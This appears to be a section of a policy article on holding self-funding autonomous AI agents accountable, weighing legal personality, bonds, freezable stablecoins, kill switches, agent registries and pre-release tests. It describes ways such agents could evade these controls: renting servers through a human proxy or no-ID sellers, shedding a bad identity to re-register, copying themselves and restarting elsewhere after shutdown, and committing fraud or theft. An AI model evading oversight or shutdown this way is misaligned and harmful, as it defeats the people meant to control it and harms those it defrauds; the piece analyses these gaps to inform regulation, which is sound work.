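### Limited personality and money to seize

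Qu and colleagues consider having the law recognise a self-sovereign agent for limited purposes, which would give it duties but not human rights. A court could fine the agent or order it to stop doing something, and the agent might have to buy insurance or post a bond, which is money set aside to compensate anyone it harms.

The main danger, as Qu and colleagues recognise, is that people could use the agent to avoid liability. Suppose the report seller has $2,000 and a false report costs a customer $50,000. If only the agent is liable, the customer recovers 4% of the loss, and a developer who has been taking the profits keeps them. Qu and colleagues would let authorities seize the agent's funds, but they would also hold liable anyone who materially enabled or benefited from its deployment, especially if they left out required safeguards.

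A $20,000 bond would raise the customer's recovery to 44%. But at a surplus of $10 a day, the agent would need about five and a half years to save that much. An insurer might provide the money sooner, for a fee, and would probably want to know who could stop the agent in an emergency. A bond would keep out many small agents, and the rest might have to give up some independence to get insurance.

The proposal also works best for developers who cooperate, because someone who wants to release an unaccountable agent won't register it or pay for a bond. The law could forbid hosts and other suppliers to serve agents without a bond, but then accountability would come mostly from the suppliers' duties, and legal personality would add fairly little.

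Developers who want to be accountable may need only a conventional organisation, like the foundation that Andy Ayrey announced for Truth Terminal. Victims could sue the organisation under existing law. But people would control the agent's money, so the agent would not be an autonomous AI DAO.

### Which controls would work?

Courts mostly act after harm has occurred, so Qu and colleagues want more emphasis on prevention. The proposed controls target different things an agent needs, and governments have adopted some of them for other purposes.

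| Control | What it acts on | What governments had done |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks by sellers of computing | Machines | The US proposed checks on foreign cloud customers in 2024, but there appears to be no final rule |
| Freezable money | Savings | A US law of 2025 requires issuers of dollar stablecoins to be able to freeze them on a lawful order |
| Kill switches in contracts | The running program | The EU requires a way to stop smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements |
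| Registries | Access to customers and suppliers | China requires providers of many public AI services to register their algorithms |
| Tests before release | The model | The EU requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks |

As of late 2026, there appears to be no national law written specifically for agents that fund themselves.

Identity checks would take effect earliest, because an agent can't do anything without a machine to run on. They would also burden everyone else the most, because every customer would have to prove who they are. An agent could still pay a person to rent a server in their own name, but investigators could then question that person. The American proposal covered only foreign customers of American companies, so sellers abroad, including those that take bitcoin without asking for a name, could have continued as before.

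Freezing an agent's money works after launch and requires no cooperation from the developer. The GENIUS Act, the American stablecoin law, takes effect by January 2027 at the latest and makes freezing, which the largest stablecoin issuers could already do, a legal duty. The law doesn't cover ether or bitcoin.

Kill switches are easy to add before launch but may be impossible to add afterwards. Hu and colleagues note that a switch defeats the purpose of a trustless agent, because whoever holds it has control. A developer could avoid this by making the switch automatic. An interviewee who had worked on Spore.fun said that if an agent's market value fell for two weeks, its "health score" would trigger a shutdown. This would remove unpopular agents, but a popular one could commit fraud for months without triggering it. A switch meant to protect the public has to respond to harm, and someone usually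 has to judge whether harm has occurred.

Even a working switch may not be enough, since according to another interviewee it is very hard to prove that an agent has shut down for good and won't start again elsewhere. The EU's requirement applies only to data-sharing agreements, which most agents have nothing to do with, and the European Commission proposed in 2025 to abolish it.

Hu and colleagues prefer rules built into the technical systems that agents share. One example is "Know Your Agent", Tomer Jordi Chaffer's proposal for a registry that would track each agent's behaviour over time. Hosts could restrict or refuse an agent with a bad record and give a reliable one more freedom, without needing to know who owned it.

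An agent with a bad record could abandon its identity and register again. A registry can discourage this by making new identities expensive or giving them few privileges at first, but honest newcomers would suffer too. A registry also affects only agents that want to deal with people who check it. An agent looking for badly written smart contracts to steal from would have no reason to register, unlike an honest agent that sells reports. The ERC-8004 registries already show how easily fake reviews can fill a voluntary system.

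Tests before release could show whether a model can rent servers, pass identity checks and copy itself. They matter most for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. But the tests can't show what a stranger will later tell the model to do, or what it will do after more training. A regulator could also hardly ban a model for writing good market reports and managing a budget well, even though a model that can do both has most of the skills a self-funding agent needs.

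The controls cover different gaps, so governments could combine them. A developer interviewed by Hu and colleagues said most agents still collapse when they lose their data feeds or access to a model. While that remains true, a regulator could stop most harmful agents by requiring their suppliers to act on reports of harm, even if no one finds the developer.
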